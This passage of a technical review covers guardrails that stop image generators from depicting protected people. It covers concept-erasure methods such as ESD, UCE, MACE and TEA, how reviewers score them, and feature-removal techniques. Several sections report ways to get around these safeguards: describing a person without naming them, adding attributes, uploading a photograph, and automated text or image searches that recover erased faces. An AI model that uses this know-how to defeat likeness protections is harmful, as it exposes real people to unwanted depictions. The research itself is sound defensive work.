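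Real face embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, which leaves more information for telling siblings apart. A small look-alike test by Hancock and colleagues suggested that software can match gender-swapped faces without confusing similar people. The digit experiments are also somewhat encouraging. When Tramèr and colleagues trained models with small rotations and shifts, which don't affect what a digit is, the models agreed with people more often about changed digits. However, those trained to withstand large pixel changes still did worse than an undefended model.

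### Large changes that keep the answer

A gender swap changes far more of a picture than the usual definition of an adversarial example allows. Two broader terms fit better. An *unrestricted* adversarial example is any input crafted to cause a model error, however large the change. A *semantic* adversarial example changes a meaningful property, such as pose, color or a facial attribute, while the correct answer stays the same. Jacobsen and colleagues, however, call a change semantic when it alters the correct answer. *DiffAttack* (2026) describes earlier work that caused face recognition errors by editing attributes or makeup instead of individual pixels.

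Most tests of vision-language models use objects, not people. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and Perin, 2024) found that people were very good at this task, while Claude 3.5 and GPT-4 often failed and Gemini 1.5 did well. When people saw the pictures only briefly, their accuracy fell to that of the weaker networks, so they apparently needed extra time to recognize objects in unusual poses. *AdvDreamer Unveils* (Ruan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found 3D changes of position that misled several models, even when the team reproduced the scenes with physical objects.

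More recent work finds similar weaknesses. In *PROGRESSLM* (2026), which tests how well models judge a task's progress, most models did substantially worse when the viewpoint changed. In *Fake or Real, Can Robots Tell?* (2025), models described ordinary objects well but did much worse with 3D-printed copies that kept the shape and changed the color and texture. A style change does something similar to a face, though a familiar face may be easier or harder to recognize than a printed object. *ColorBench* (2025) isolates the effect of color by shifting the hue of all or part of an image and asking questions whose answers don't depend on color.

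Training against small pixel changes doesn't seem to help with these larger ones. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on difficult images, including unaltered photographs that people recognize about 90% of the time. Versions of the image-text network CLIP with extra training against pixel noise did worse than ordinary CLIP in most cases, and they were right on only 34% of the unaltered photographs. On generated pictures of animals with odd colors, weather or poses, ordinary CLIP was right just 38% of the time. SigLIP2, a newer network of the same general type, did best overall.

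Some current models also show excessive invariance. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) edited pictures of familiar things to change the number of some part, such as a rabbit's ears, and asked 16 models to count that part. The models' average accuracy fell from 91.6% on normal pictures to 49.5% on edited ones, while the accuracy of human viewers' majority votes fell only from 98.9% to 97.5%. In 77% of their errors on edited pictures, the models gave the usual number. They missed removals more often than additions.

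The models seemed to recognize the animal and then answer from memory. When Alzahrani and colleagues blurred everything except the parts to be counted, accuracy rose by 4.3 points. Most of the 16 models were open-weight, and all ran with reasoning switched off in the main test. Switching it on for four of them raised accuracy by 3.8 points. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) found the same weakness with yes-or-no questions. Five models were always right about the original pictures but averaged 25% accuracy on altered ones, such as a puma with five legs.

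A guardrail that relied on such a model might mistake someone else for a senator because they have the same glasses and haircut. None of these studies tested this, or whether a model still recognizes a person after a change of gender, age or stated kinship.

The strongest models do much better on simple visual questions but are not fully consistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in groups of four close variants. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average chance of getting all four variants right on four tries each was 85.8%. Vision tasks accounted for 73% of wrong answers. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had missed during development, which makes the test harder than it looks. Still, a guardrail has to be right repeatedly,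 because users can rephrase a request and try again.

Reducing one kind of failure doesn't always increase the other. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (Lee, 2025) tested nine image-text models with 40,000 pictures. Some captions were reworded without changing their meaning, so the match score should have stayed the same. Others named a wrong object, color or number, so the score should have dropped. The best models did well on both tests. EVA02-CLIP's score moved by only 0.005 on average when the wording changed, and it preferred the correct caption to the false one 90% of the time. A small SigLIP model did badly on both. Its score moved by 0.055 on average, and it preferred the correct caption only 47% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. SigLIP2, which led Jia and colleagues' tests, chose correctly 65% of the time in Lee's, so a model that does well on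 altered images may not do well on altered text.

### Where the comparison fails

There is no agreed way to measure the distance between two requests. Changing "the senator" to "the senator's brother" adds one word and refers to a different person, while turning a photograph into an ink drawing can alter every pixel and still show the same person. Without a distance measure, a developer can't set a limit ε or prove a guarantee like the digit model's, and can only test particular changes. Face embeddings provide a distance between pictures, but a prompt check runs before there is a picture.

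The digit experiments also involved a single model that classified a fixed image, whereas a guardrail fails when its decision is wrong for the image the generator produces. A diffusion model starts from random noise, so the same request may produce the senator's face on one try and a stranger's on the next. For a prompt check, the correct answer o(x*) is therefore uncertain until the image exists. A new version of the generator that preserves faces better can also make a guardrail start to fail, even if the request and the guardrail stay the same. An output check is closer to the digit model because it classifies the finished image.

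These changes don't require optimization either. Researchers usually find adversarial examples with software that tries many alterations and keeps those that push the model toward a mistake. Jia and colleagues found their odd animal pictures this way, by searching through written descriptions. Jacobsen and colleagues' definition of a perturbation-based adversarial example requires that an algorithm created it. The gardener's birthday card came from an ordinary request by someone who wanted to please an aunt, so by that definition it isn't an adversarial example, even if it passes a guardrail that should have blocked it. A defense that looks for traces of artificial pixel noise would find none in the card. Researchers can also usefully measure how often a guardrail fails on everyday requests, whereas those who study adversarial examples mostly test whether any failure exists within the limit.

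Finally, the oracle for a guardrail is a population of viewers who may disagree. People agreed almost completely about untouched digits, but Tramèr and colleagues needed a 70% agreement threshold for the altered ones, and some never reached it. Disagreement is common with ordinary pictures too. *HumanVQA* (2026) collected four to nine answers to each question about a picture, and the answers all matched in only 22% to 45% of cases, depending on the viewing conditions.

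Researchers can treat disagreement on many visual questions as human error, because the answer, such as the number of mugs in a picture, doesn't depend on who is looking. In Kelly and colleagues' final set of questions, individual people were right 91% of the time, and the researchers attributed all the wrong answers to human error rather than to ambiguous questions. Whether someone is recognizable in a picture does depend on the viewer. A student who fails to recognize a celebrity in a childhood photograph hasn't made an error, even though the celebrity's old classmates might all recognize them immediately.

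## Does erasing a person from a model remove the face or only the name?

A filter has to recognize a protected person in the request or the picture, and viewers don't always agree on who a picture shows. Concept erasure tries to make this recognition unnecessary by changing the generator so that it can no longer draw the person.

Erasure appeals especially to developers who publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what it draws. Lu, Wang and colleagues (*MACE*, 2024) point out that anyone with the source code can bypass a filter. Retraining the model without the person in its data would be more thorough, but they estimate that this would take more than 150,000 hours on an A100 processor for Stable Diffusion, a widely used open-weight generator. Researchers therefore edit the finished model.

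Most published methods change only how the model responds to a person's name. An edit could in principle remove everything the model has learned about the person's face.

### ESD, UCE and MACE

In *Unlearn in Context*, Pham, Truong and colleagues (2026) sort erasure methods into two families. One changes the noise estimates a diffusion model makes when prompted with a name, and the other changes how the model processes the words.

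ESD, which Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues introduced in 2023, belongs to the family that changes noise estimates. Diffusion generators normally exaggerate the difference between their estimates with and without the request. ESD reverses this for a single name. A frozen copy of the original model supplies both estimates, and engineers train the edited model to respond to the name with

ε_target = ε_without − η · (ε_with − ε_without)

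where η is a positive number that sets the strength. The difference in brackets is the direction in which the name usually pulls the picture, so the minus sign makes the name push the picture away from the person's features. The method needs no photographs, because the model's own reaction to the name shows which way to move. Several later methods instead train the model to respond to the name as it used to respond to a neutral phrase such as "a person".

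UCE, published in 2024, edits cross-attention, the part of the network where words influence the picture. Two tables of weights, W_k and W_v, turn each token's numbers into a "key" and a "value". Each patch of the unfinished picture has a "query", and the network compares the query with the keys to decide how much each token should affect that patch. It then adds up the tokens' values in those proportions. UCE replaces each table W with a new table W′ that minimizes

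‖W′e − Wa‖² + Σ ‖W′p − Wp‖²

Here e is the name, a is a neutral phrase, and each p is a phrase the model should keep treating as before. The left-hand term is small when the name produces what the neutral phrase used to produce, and the sum is small when the other phrases still produce the same results. Engineers can solve for the minimum directly, without any training. *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the whole edit takes about two seconds.

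A simplified case shows how far such an edit reaches. Suppose that e has length 1 and that the edit preserves every direction at right angles to it. For any other input q, the solution is then

W′q = Wq + (e · q) · W(a − e)

so the edit changes q in proportion to e · q, its overlap with the name. If another celebrity's name has an overlap of 0.5, perhaps because of a shared first name, it receives half of the change. A description with no overlap receives none. If that description led to the person's face before the edit, it still does.

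Lu and colleagues designed MACE to erase many people at once. They noticed that information about a name spreads to the tokens around it. When they replaced the numbers representing "puppy" with those of the marker that ends the request, the model still drew a puppy. MACE therefore starts with a direct edit like UCE's but applies it to the words around the name, so that the model treats them as if the request had said "a person" instead.

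Next, MACE weakens the name itself. The original model draws eight pictures of the celebrity, and software outlines the person in each one. Training then minimizes

Σ ‖A ⊙ M‖²

where A maps how strongly a token of the name affects each patch, and M is 1 inside the outline and 0 outside it. This reduces the name's influence on the part of the picture where the person appears. Each celebrity gets a small set of additional weights, and another direct calculation merges all the sets into one model.

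Erasing one person can also damage a model's portraits of others who share the name, as with Bill Clinton and Bill Murray. Both portraits start as a vague outline that could become anyone, and the identity emerges only as the noise clears. To reduce this damage, MACE concentrates its training on the later, less noisy steps.

In the largest test, Lu and colleagues erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Recognition software identified the right person in 96.5% of the original model's pictures of these celebrities and in 4.3% of the edited model's. For 100 other celebrities whom the model was supposed to keep, recognition fell from 93.9% to 84.6%. The edit to the surrounding words alone left 67.8% of the erased celebrities' pictures recognizable.

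All three methods start from the person's name rather than a photograph or a face embedding. ESD measures how the name changes the model's output, UCE redirects the name's numerical representation, and MACE uses the name to generate training images and then weakens the effect of its tokens.

### How researchers score an erasure

The recognition software in these tests is usually the GIPHY Celebrity Detector, a classifier that names the celebrity it considers most likely. Researchers want a low recognition rate for erased people (Acc_e) and a high one for everyone else (Acc_s). Lu and colleagues combine the two in a harmonic mean:

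H = 2 / (1/(1 − Acc_e) + 1/Acc_s)

A model scores well only if it stops drawing the erased celebrities and still draws the others. MACE scores 89.8% after erasing 100 celebrities. The unedited model scores 6.8% because it still draws everyone, and a model that could no longer draw any celebrity would score 0.

The pictures come from five templates: a portrait, a sketch, an oil painting, an official photograph and a picture at a public event. Two change the style, but none changes the person's gender, age or stated kinship. Farashah and colleagues used the same templates in 2026.

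The pooled results still allow a rough estimate for style. If each template supplied a fifth of the 2,500 pictures of erased celebrities, 1,000 were sketches or oil paintings. The classifier recognized about 108 of the 2,500 pictures after MACE's edits, so even if all 108 were sketches or paintings, it recognized no more than 11% of that group. By the same reasoning, it recognized at least 91% of the unedited model's sketches and paintings, so it can recognize drawn faces. Judging by this classifier's results, asking for a drawing of a named celebrity does not defeat MACE.

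No such estimate is possible for gender, age or kinship. Researchers who added those changes to the test would also have to check that the classifier could still recognize the person afterward. If it failed to recognize the senator depicted as a woman, it would wrongly count the erasure as successful. OpenAI's automated grader has the same weakness.

Farashah and colleagues describe another flaw in the scoring. A picture without a detectable face counts as "not recognized", so a method can improve its score by no longer drawing people. When they erased one, five or ten celebrities with ESD, only 66% to 74% of the pictures contained a face. With UCE, the share stayed above 98%. Lu and colleagues had already noticed that ESD's pictures often lost their human likeness.

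Suppose a classifier recognizes an erased celebrity in 6% of all pictures, but only two-thirds of the pictures contain a face. The classifier then recognizes the celebrity in 9% of the pictures with faces. If a customer asks for the celebrity's portrait and gets a landscape, the picture complies with a rule against depicting that person, so the provider might accept it even if the customer is disappointed. But a landscape is poor evidence that the model can no longer produce the celebrity's face.

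Lu and colleagues selected celebrities whom the original model drew so well that the classifier recognized more than 99% of their portraits. The results therefore don't cover someone like the television gardener, whom a model might draw accurately on some attempts and not on others.

### Erased objects that come back

The most systematic test of changed requests concerns objects. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested whether an erased object returns when a request adds an attribute or names a more specific kind. They took 79 types of object from a standard picture collection and varied the size, color and material in the prompt. Each attribute had three possible values or was left out, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts per object and 5,056 in total. They applied six erasure methods, including ESD, UCE and MACE, to Stable Diffusion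 and generated four pictures per prompt.

Before erasure, recognition software found the requested object in about 92% of pictures. Afterward, it still found objects that should have disappeared in 23% to 35% of cases, depending on the method and the software. Erasing a broad category was especially unreliable. For six categories, their members still appeared more than 80% of the time. For example, a model still drew cars after "vehicle" was erased. After "bird" was erased, a model stopped drawing birds for a plain request but still drew one when the prompt specified a red bird.

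The edits also reduced accuracy on objects that the models were supposed to keep, from about 92% to between 53% and 68%. Attributes sometimes moved to the wrong object. After the team erased "couch", a request for a blue couch and a potted plant produced a blue plant.

Saha and colleagues left the category "person" out of the benchmark, so any conclusion about identity is an inference. A request for a named senator at eighty resembles a request for a red bird, since both keep the erased word and add an attribute. If erasure fails for people as it does for birds, asking for a different age could bring back the face. But a face depends on much finer detail than the outline of a bird, so damage that leaves a bird recognizable might still make a person unrecognizable.

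The result about broad categories applies more directly to rules that cover "public figures" as a class. A provider that erased only that phrase should expect prompts with individual names to keep working, much as "car" still worked after "vehicle" was erased. Saha and colleagues got better results by erasing the members of a category one after another than by erasing them all at once or erasing only the category. The provider would therefore need a list of names, as it does for a gallery of reference photographs.

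Kinship fits the benchmark less neatly, because a senator's brother is not a kind of senator in the way that a red bird is a kind of bird. If the brother is a real person, the model should still be able to depict him after the senator is erased.

### Descriptions that leave out the name

Liu, An and colleagues (2024) tested this on people in *RealEra* by describing celebrities without naming them. They wrote one description for each of five celebrities, using a film role, the companies the person had founded or an honorary title. They then generated pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.4 before and after erasing the celebrity's name. The table shows how often the classifier recognized the celebrity. The bottom row gives the average rate for the celebrities each model was supposed to keep.

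| Described without a name | Unedited model | ESD | UCE | MACE | RealEra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom Cruise | 20.7% | 0% | 0% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| Elon Musk | 43.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Jennifer Lawrence | 82.1% | 1.5% | 0% | 26.0% | 11.6% |
| Mariah Carey | 0.7% | 0% | 0% | 2.2% | 0% |
| Leonardo DiCaprio | 1.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| *Other celebrities, by name* | *97.4%* | *47.7%* | *81.4%* | *96.5%* | *91.3%* |

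The results for Carey and DiCaprio are almost uninformative because the unedited model rarely drew them from these descriptions. The results for the other three show that erasing a name can affect more than the name. The description of Musk produced a recognizable picture 43% of the time before erasure and 0% of the time after erasure with any of the four methods. In the simplified formula, the description probably overlapped with the name, so the edit changed both.

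The overlap was not always large enough. After MACE had erased Lawrence's name, a description of her still produced a recognizable picture about a quarter of the time. Descriptions worked less often against ESD and UCE, but these methods also made other celebrities harder to recognize. ESD cut recognition of the people it was supposed to keep by about half, so its low scores for descriptions may reflect general damage to faces, or pictures without faces, more than precise erasure.

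RealEra is Liu and colleagues' own attempt to catch such descriptions. It adds random changes η to the name's numbers e and keeps only the changed versions that stay near the original:

d(e, e + η) ≤ D and S₂ ≤ cos(e, e + η) ≤ S₁

It then erases these nearby versions along with the name and tells the model to leave more distant points as they were. This raises the same difficulty as choosing the limit ε for adversarial examples. A film role may lie farther from an actress's name than another actress does, so no single limit would include the role and exclude the other actress. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off. Compared with MACE, their method more than halved the remaining recognition for Lawrence but made practically no difference for Cruise, and it did somewhat more damage to the model's depiction of other celebrities.

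Five celebrities with one description each are too few to estimate how often descriptions work in general, but they show that a model can lose the link between a name and a face while still linking other words to that face.

### Ten celebrities in eight kinds of request

Pham and colleagues erased ten celebrities together and generated 2,000 pictures from eight levels of request, all of which kept the person's name. The simplest level used only the name. Others added an action, one or two companions or objects, or a more natural scene, and the last three asked for a close-up, a half-length view or a full-length view. None of the levels changed the person's gender, age or kinship, or the picture's artistic style.

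The vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-72B, rather than a celebrity classifier, compared each picture with a reference photograph and rated the resemblance from 0 to 4. The researchers converted these ratings to a scale from 0 to 100, so a score of 12 is an average resemblance and does not mean that 12% of pictures showed the person.

ESD scored 11.8 and UCE 4.5, where lower scores mean better erasure. ACE, a more recent method that preserved other celebrities much better, scored 29.5. ESD and two related methods did well on the bare name but noticeably worse on more complicated requests. They suppressed roughly the phrase their developers used in training.

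Pham and colleagues then changed the training to include some of that variety. For methods that work on noise estimates, they added the same context c to the name and to its neutral replacement, and minimized

‖ε′(c + name) − ε(c + neutral)‖²

where ε is the original model's estimate and ε′ the edited model's. For example, the edited model learns to treat a named actor waving as the original model treated an ordinary man waving. Because the waving appears on both sides, the training pushes the model to remove the actor and keep the gesture. This lowered ESD's score from 11.8 to 5.5 and ACE's from 29.5 to 13.5. A related change to UCE, which blends the name's numbers with those of general words such as "a man", lowered its score from 4.5 to 2.8.

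A developer could use the same pairing for surface attributes by teaching the model to treat a named actor at eighty as any man of eighty. The researchers did not try this, and their scoring method would need attention first. Under its instructions, facial features are decisive, but the scoring model also compares body shape, skin tone, hair and clothing. A gender swap changes several of these, but viewers may still recognize the face, so the score could fall even if the erasure had failed.

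### What remains in the network

TEA, the method Farashah and colleagues propose, makes it easy to separate the name from the face because it retrains only the text encoder and leaves the network that generates the image unchanged.

During training, a small extra network called a discriminator looks at the encoder's output and tries to tell requests that contain the celebrity from similar requests that don't. The encoder learns to make the two indistinguishable, while a second training goal keeps the harmless requests close to their original numbers. Farashah and colleagues prove a limit on what can go wrong:

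risk_named ≤ risk_neutral + ½ · d

Each risk is the chance that one kind of request, named or neutral, produces the erased person. The term ½ · d is the largest difference between the rates at which any classifier in a suitably broad class flags the two kinds. Suppose the best classifier flags 6% of named requests and 1% of neutral ones, so ½ · d is 5%. If neutral requests never produce the erased person, named requests do so at most 5% of the time. The guarantee covers only the kinds of request used in the calculation.

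The classifier recognized fewer than 1% of the pictures of erased celebrities, whether the team had erased one, five or ten. At least 96.8% of the pictures still contained a face, so empty scenes do not explain the low score. This is an excellent erasure by the usual measure, but the drawing network has not changed, so it still contains everything it had learned about those ten faces.

Other methods do alter the drawing network, but the faces can often still be recovered. Farashah and colleagues also ran an automated search, with full access to the weights, for text that would make the erased models draw the celebrity again. It succeeded in 92% of 50 attempts against ESD, 76% against UCE and 4% against TEA. A short piece of text can't contain a likeness, so the recovered faces must have come largely from the models. TEA is better at blocking recovery through text, although it removes nothing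 from the drawing network.

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TINA+*, used a picture of an erased concept, rather than text, to test whether the edited model could still generate it. Across twelve erasure methods and four kinds of erasure task, they found that the models often could, even where text-based attacks had largely stopped working. They conclude that current methods often cut a concept's link to words but leave the visual knowledge in place.

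This kind of test can easily give false positives. The same researchers found that, with enough freedom to fit the target picture, they could make even a randomly initialized network reproduce it. That network hadn't been trained, so the content must have come from the picture they supplied. Getting a face back out of an erased model therefore doesn't prove that the model retained it. *TINA+* suppresses these false positives by penalizing reconstructions that depart too far from the normal course of a diffusion process.

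That makes the result more convincing, but it still doesn't prove that the model has retained the person's face, because a generator that has learned about faces in general might reproduce a stranger's photograph fairly well. A more informative test would compare an erased celebrity with someone who never appeared in the training data. If the model reproduced both equally well, the result would show only that it can draw faces.

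The evidence suggests that erasure mostly removes the name and some of the words the model associates with it. The main evidence is that TEA leaves the drawing network untouched and that text searches recovered faces from models edited with ESD and UCE. *TINA+* adds a different kind of support.

For many requests, removing only the name may be enough to prevent a likeness. If a user asks for a named senator's brother, an edited model should treat the senator's name roughly as "a person", so the brother in the picture could look like anybody. The same reasoning applies to a female or elderly version of the senator. Erasure could therefore work well against these changes, because it acts before the picture exists and doesn't have to recognize the altered face. None of these tests included such requests, so this is a prediction from how the methods work.

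When a user uploads a photograph to a generator like PhotoMaker, the face can reach the drawing network without the name. If a provider had erased the gardener's name, a user who typed it would probably get a birthday card showing some other white-haired woman with a pumpkin, but a user who uploaded her photograph and asked for the same card could still get the gardener. Her face would not need to have been in the model's training data, so erasing her from the model more thoroughly might not help either. Some later methods use sparse autoencoders to look for a person in the model's internal activity, and could in principle respond to the face as well as the name.

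### From Stable Diffusion 1.4 to current generators

Lu, Liu and Farashah, each with colleagues, ran their celebrity tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which dates from 2022. Saha and colleagues also used versions 1.5 and 2.1. Current generators differ from these in ways that could make erasure harder.

Farashah and colleagues applied TEA to newer models, but only to remove nudity and artistic styles. After erasure, an average of 1.1% of adversarial requests still produced nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4, compared with 7.5% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 24.5% on FLUX.1-dev, a generator from another company. For FLUX, the team reused text encoders trained for Stable Diffusion 3.5 without adapting them. The detector also mistook some clothed people for nudes, so the true rate on FLUX is probably lower. These figures don't measure how often faces survive erasure, but they are a reason not to assume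 that success on version 1.4 will carry over to newer models.

The text encoders are one likely cause. In the older model's encoder, a token takes information only from the tokens before it. Stable Diffusion 3.5 uses three encoders, and in one of them every token takes information from every other. A name can therefore affect every token in the request, which makes MACE's observation about the puppy more important. The drawing network has also changed. UCE and MACE edit a cross-attention layout that newer models have replaced, and Farashah and colleagues found that most of the training-based methods in their comparison did not apply to Stable Diffusion 3.5. ESD's formula needs noise estimates, which an autoregressive generator like the one OpenAI introduced in 2025 doesn't make.

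Commercial services also process a request before it reaches the image generator. DALL·E 3 drew public figures even after ChatGPT had removed their names from the request, and an erasure tied to the name would have done little to prevent this. A provider that uses both measures would need to test them together, because replacing a name with a description could lead the erased model to draw a person it would not have drawn from the name.

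The finding that visual knowledge survives erasure is more likely than any particular success rate to apply to newer image generators. Xiang and colleagues report the same weakness in more than one type of diffusion model. A newer generator that has learned more faces in greater detail also has more visual knowledge to remove.

Even a successful erasure may not last. Pham and colleagues cite research in which erased concepts came back after further training on apparently unrelated data. Companies regularly update their models and would have to repeat the tests each time. Farashah and colleagues did not examine deliberate retraining, which is a particular concern for open-weight models because users can train them at home.

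The number of protected people may be the greatest obstacle. MACE's combined score declined as Lu and colleagues increased the number of erased celebrities from 10 to 100, and they warn that this could limit attempts to erase thousands. The service imagined earlier, with 10,000 protected people, would need a hundred times as many erasures as their largest test, and would have to edit the model again whenever another person asked for protection.

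## Can identity be removed from a model's internal features?

Erasing a person's name from a model may not stop other words or an uploaded photograph from producing the face. As a request passes through the model, each layer turns it into long lists of numbers, called activations. If some part of those numbers represents the person, removing that part might prevent the likeness even when the request never mentions the name. Researchers first worked out how to hide a property encoded in a list of numbers, and later applied the idea to image generators.

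### Hiding a property from linear classifiers

The simplest assumption is that a model stores a property such as gender along a straight line, with activations becoming more female in one direction and more male in the other. A linear classifier looks for such a line. It multiplies each number in the activation x by a weight, adds the products and checks whether the total exceeds a cutoff.

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, turn the classifier's own weights against it. They train a linear classifier, take its list of weights w, and remove the part of x that lies along w:

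x′ = x − (w · x / ‖w‖²) · w

Afterward w · x′ is 0 for every input, so this classifier gives the same output for all of them. A new classifier can often still predict the property from another direction, so the researchers train one, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear classifier does better than guessing. They call the method iterative nullspace projection, because the nullspace of w is the set of inputs x for which w · x is 0.

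They tried it on GloVe, a collection that represents each English word as a list of numbers. At first, a linear classifier could tell male-leaning words from female-leaning ones with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds, its accuracy was 49.3%, about the same as guessing. But a small neural network, which can draw curved boundaries, still got 85.0% right.

A later method, LEACE, needs only one step and changes the data as little as possible. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, start from a precise definition. A representation *linearly guards* a property if no linear predictor can do better than one that ignores the representation and always gives the same answer. They proved that this happens exactly when the groups with and without the property have the same average. For a yes-or-no property z that applies to a share p of the inputs,

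Cov(x, z) = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)

where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of the two groups. The averages are therefore equal exactly when the covariance is zero. Equal averages are enough to defeat linear predictors because a linear score, averaged over a group, equals the score of the group's average. LEACE makes the averages equal with the formula

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − m)

It first subtracts the average m from x. W rescales the data so it varies equally in every direction, P picks out the part that varies with the property, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result from x removes a single direction if the property is yes-or-no.

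Two groups can have the same average on a feature and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose half of one group has a value of −2 and half has +2, while everyone in the other group has 0. Both averages are 0, so no linear predictor can use the feature, but squaring it separates the groups perfectly.

The same happens with real data. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied LEACE to activations from four general-purpose image networks, using photographs of celebrities labeled with attributes such as smiling. It then measured how often a classifier gave a picture with the attribute a higher score than one without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On new pictures, the rate was between 0.538 and 0.554 for linear classifiers, but between 0.863 and 0.903 for small neural networks.

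An image generator is also a nonlinear network, so it may use information that no linear classifier can find. Belrose and colleagues cite research suggesting that networks often store concepts along straight directions. If so, linear erasure might be enough in practice. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that a common way of steering generators, subtracting a concept's direction from the activations, is equivalent to LEACE when the data is suitably standardized. The proof extends LEACE's protection against linear classifiers to this method but adds none against nonlinear ones.

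### Gender and identity in a face embedding

If gender and identity were fully separable, a provider could build a face matcher that treats a senator and his gender-swapped portrait alike. In *TEMPER*, Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested how well methods hide gender in ArcFace embeddings while keeping them useful for recognizing people. They trained classifiers to predict gender from the altered embeddings of some people and tested them on others. One method, LEACE, reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 65.1% to 48.0%, where guessing gives 50%. A neural network's accuracy was 95.8% before LEACE and 96.0% after it.

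Their own method, TEMPER, trains the edit against a neural classifier while keeping the embeddings of the same person's pictures close together. It reduced the gender accuracy of the best of four kinds of classifier to 52.5% or less, and the altered embeddings still matched 82.4% of true pairs at a low false-match rate, compared with 76.7% for the best earlier method. The researchers also found that the edit has to be tested with newly trained classifiers. In one variant, the classifier used during training fell to 51.8% or less, but a new one still identified gender correctly at least 62.2% of the time.

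Gender cannot be completely separated from identity without losing some recognition accuracy. Each person in the data has one gender label, so anyone who can work out the identity Y from an embedding R can look up the gender C. The remaining uncertainty about gender, H(C | R), is then 0, but hiding gender completely would require H(C | R) = H(C), which is greater than 0.

*An Attack on Facial Soft-biometric Privacy Enhancement* (Osorio-Roig and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack on a method that protects embeddings by shuffling blocks of numbers. Gender classifiers were right only 52.37% of the time on the protected embeddings. But Öztürk and colleagues recount that Osorio-Roig's team recovered gender by comparing these embeddings with a small labeled collection protected in the same way.

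Knowing that someone is a man doesn't reveal which man he is, so removing a senator's identity from a generator could in principle leave its ability to draw men intact.

George and colleagues tried this kind of removal on the general-purpose networks that they had compared with face recognition. They averaged each person's embeddings to cancel out pose and lighting, and collected the main directions U in which these averages differ. They then applied the projection

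P = I − UUᵀ

which deletes those directions from every embedding. For CLIP they removed 192 of 512 dimensions. With 16 reference pictures per person, the share of true pairs that a linear matcher recognized fell from 19.8% to 13.0% on one dataset and from 14.1% to 2.3% on another. CLIP kept at least 98% of its accuracy at sorting everyday pictures. A small neural network also found little identity afterward, though George and colleagues stress that they can't guarantee this for stronger ones.

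The projection removes the features that distinguish people from one another. Enforcing a rule that protects one senator requires a narrower method that deletes only his features.

### Splitting activations into features

One senator shares a profession, an age group and perhaps a haircut with many other people, so a direction that points toward him also points partly toward them. A *sparse autoencoder* offers a finer description by rewriting an activation as a few active features out of many. Its encoder turns the activation h into a much longer list z, in which all but the k largest entries are set to 0, and its decoder tries to rebuild h from that list:

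z = TopK(ReLU(E · h + b)), ĥ = D · z

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Training adjusts E, b and D until ĥ is close to h. It doesn't specify what the features should mean, but some of them respond to a recognizable concept, and an engineer can weaken that concept by reducing one number.

*SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) attaches the autoencoder to the drawing network, just after the words influence the picture. This is a promising place to look for a face because the activations there depend on the emerging picture as well as the text. The paper reports that the method makes generation about 10% slower and is less accurate at removing concepts that the autoencoder never saw in training. *SAEmnesia* (2025) adds that one concept may be spread over several features, which makes it harder to remove. SAeUron's main benchmark covers artistic styles and objects, so the celebrity results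 described below come from other researchers' comparison.

Tian, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing*, work on the text encoder instead. They collect the features that respond most strongly to a celebrity's name and discard any that also respond to a list of concepts the model should keep:

F_erase = F_target \ (F_kept,1 ∪ F_kept,2 ∪ …)

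Whenever a request activates the remaining features, the method scales them down. Passing text through an autoencoder always distorts it slightly, so Tian and colleagues added a gate. If the size of the reconstruction error indicates that the text contains no erased concept, the gate passes the original activation through unchanged.

The researchers erased 50 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The usual celebrity classifier then recognized none of them in the new pictures. It recognized 89.12% of the pictures of 100 other celebrities, the same share as for the unedited model, probably because the gate left those requests unchanged. But the researchers had trained the autoencoder on the names of both groups, so the result may not hold for a celebrity whose name wasn't in the training data. Encouragingly, the edit barely changed the pictures for 10,000 requests written by real users, which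 weren't in the training data.

The gate is, in effect, a prompt check inside the generator. It processes text in a richer form than a blocklist does, but it still has to identify the erased person from the request.

### How Counterfactual Feature Steering works

In *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning* (November 2026), Shivam, Adjeroh and colleagues aim to erase one person while protecting *neighboring identities*, other people whom the model represents close to the erased one. Their method also uses a sparse autoencoder on the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4, but it measures how strongly each token points to the target and removes only that amount.

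They began with 4,000 prompts that named 100 celebrities. For each target, the prompts naming that person form the forget set, and all the others form the retain set. The team ran both sets through the autoencoder and recorded the average μ and the spread σ of every feature at each token position. Feature i then receives the score

S_i = (μᶠ_i − λ · μʳ_i) / (σᶠ_i + σʳ_i + ε)

where f stands for the forget set, r for the retain set, and every term is an average over token positions. The score is high for a feature that responds strongly to the target and weakly to other people. Dividing by the spread lowers the score of erratic features, which would make the edit unpredictable. The constant λ sets how much a feature loses for responding to others, and ε prevents division by 0.

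The method keeps the 48 highest-scoring features. At each token position, it takes the difference μᶠ − μʳ, sets all features outside those 48 to 0, and scales the result to length 1. The resulting direction d points from the average retained request toward the target.

When a user sends a request, the method computes each token's features z and measures the alignment

α = max((z − μ) · d, 0)

where μ is the retain set's average. It then changes the features to

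z′ = z − sαd

with a strength s between 0 and 1. The decoder translates the change back into the text encoder's own numbers, and the drawing network continues as usual.

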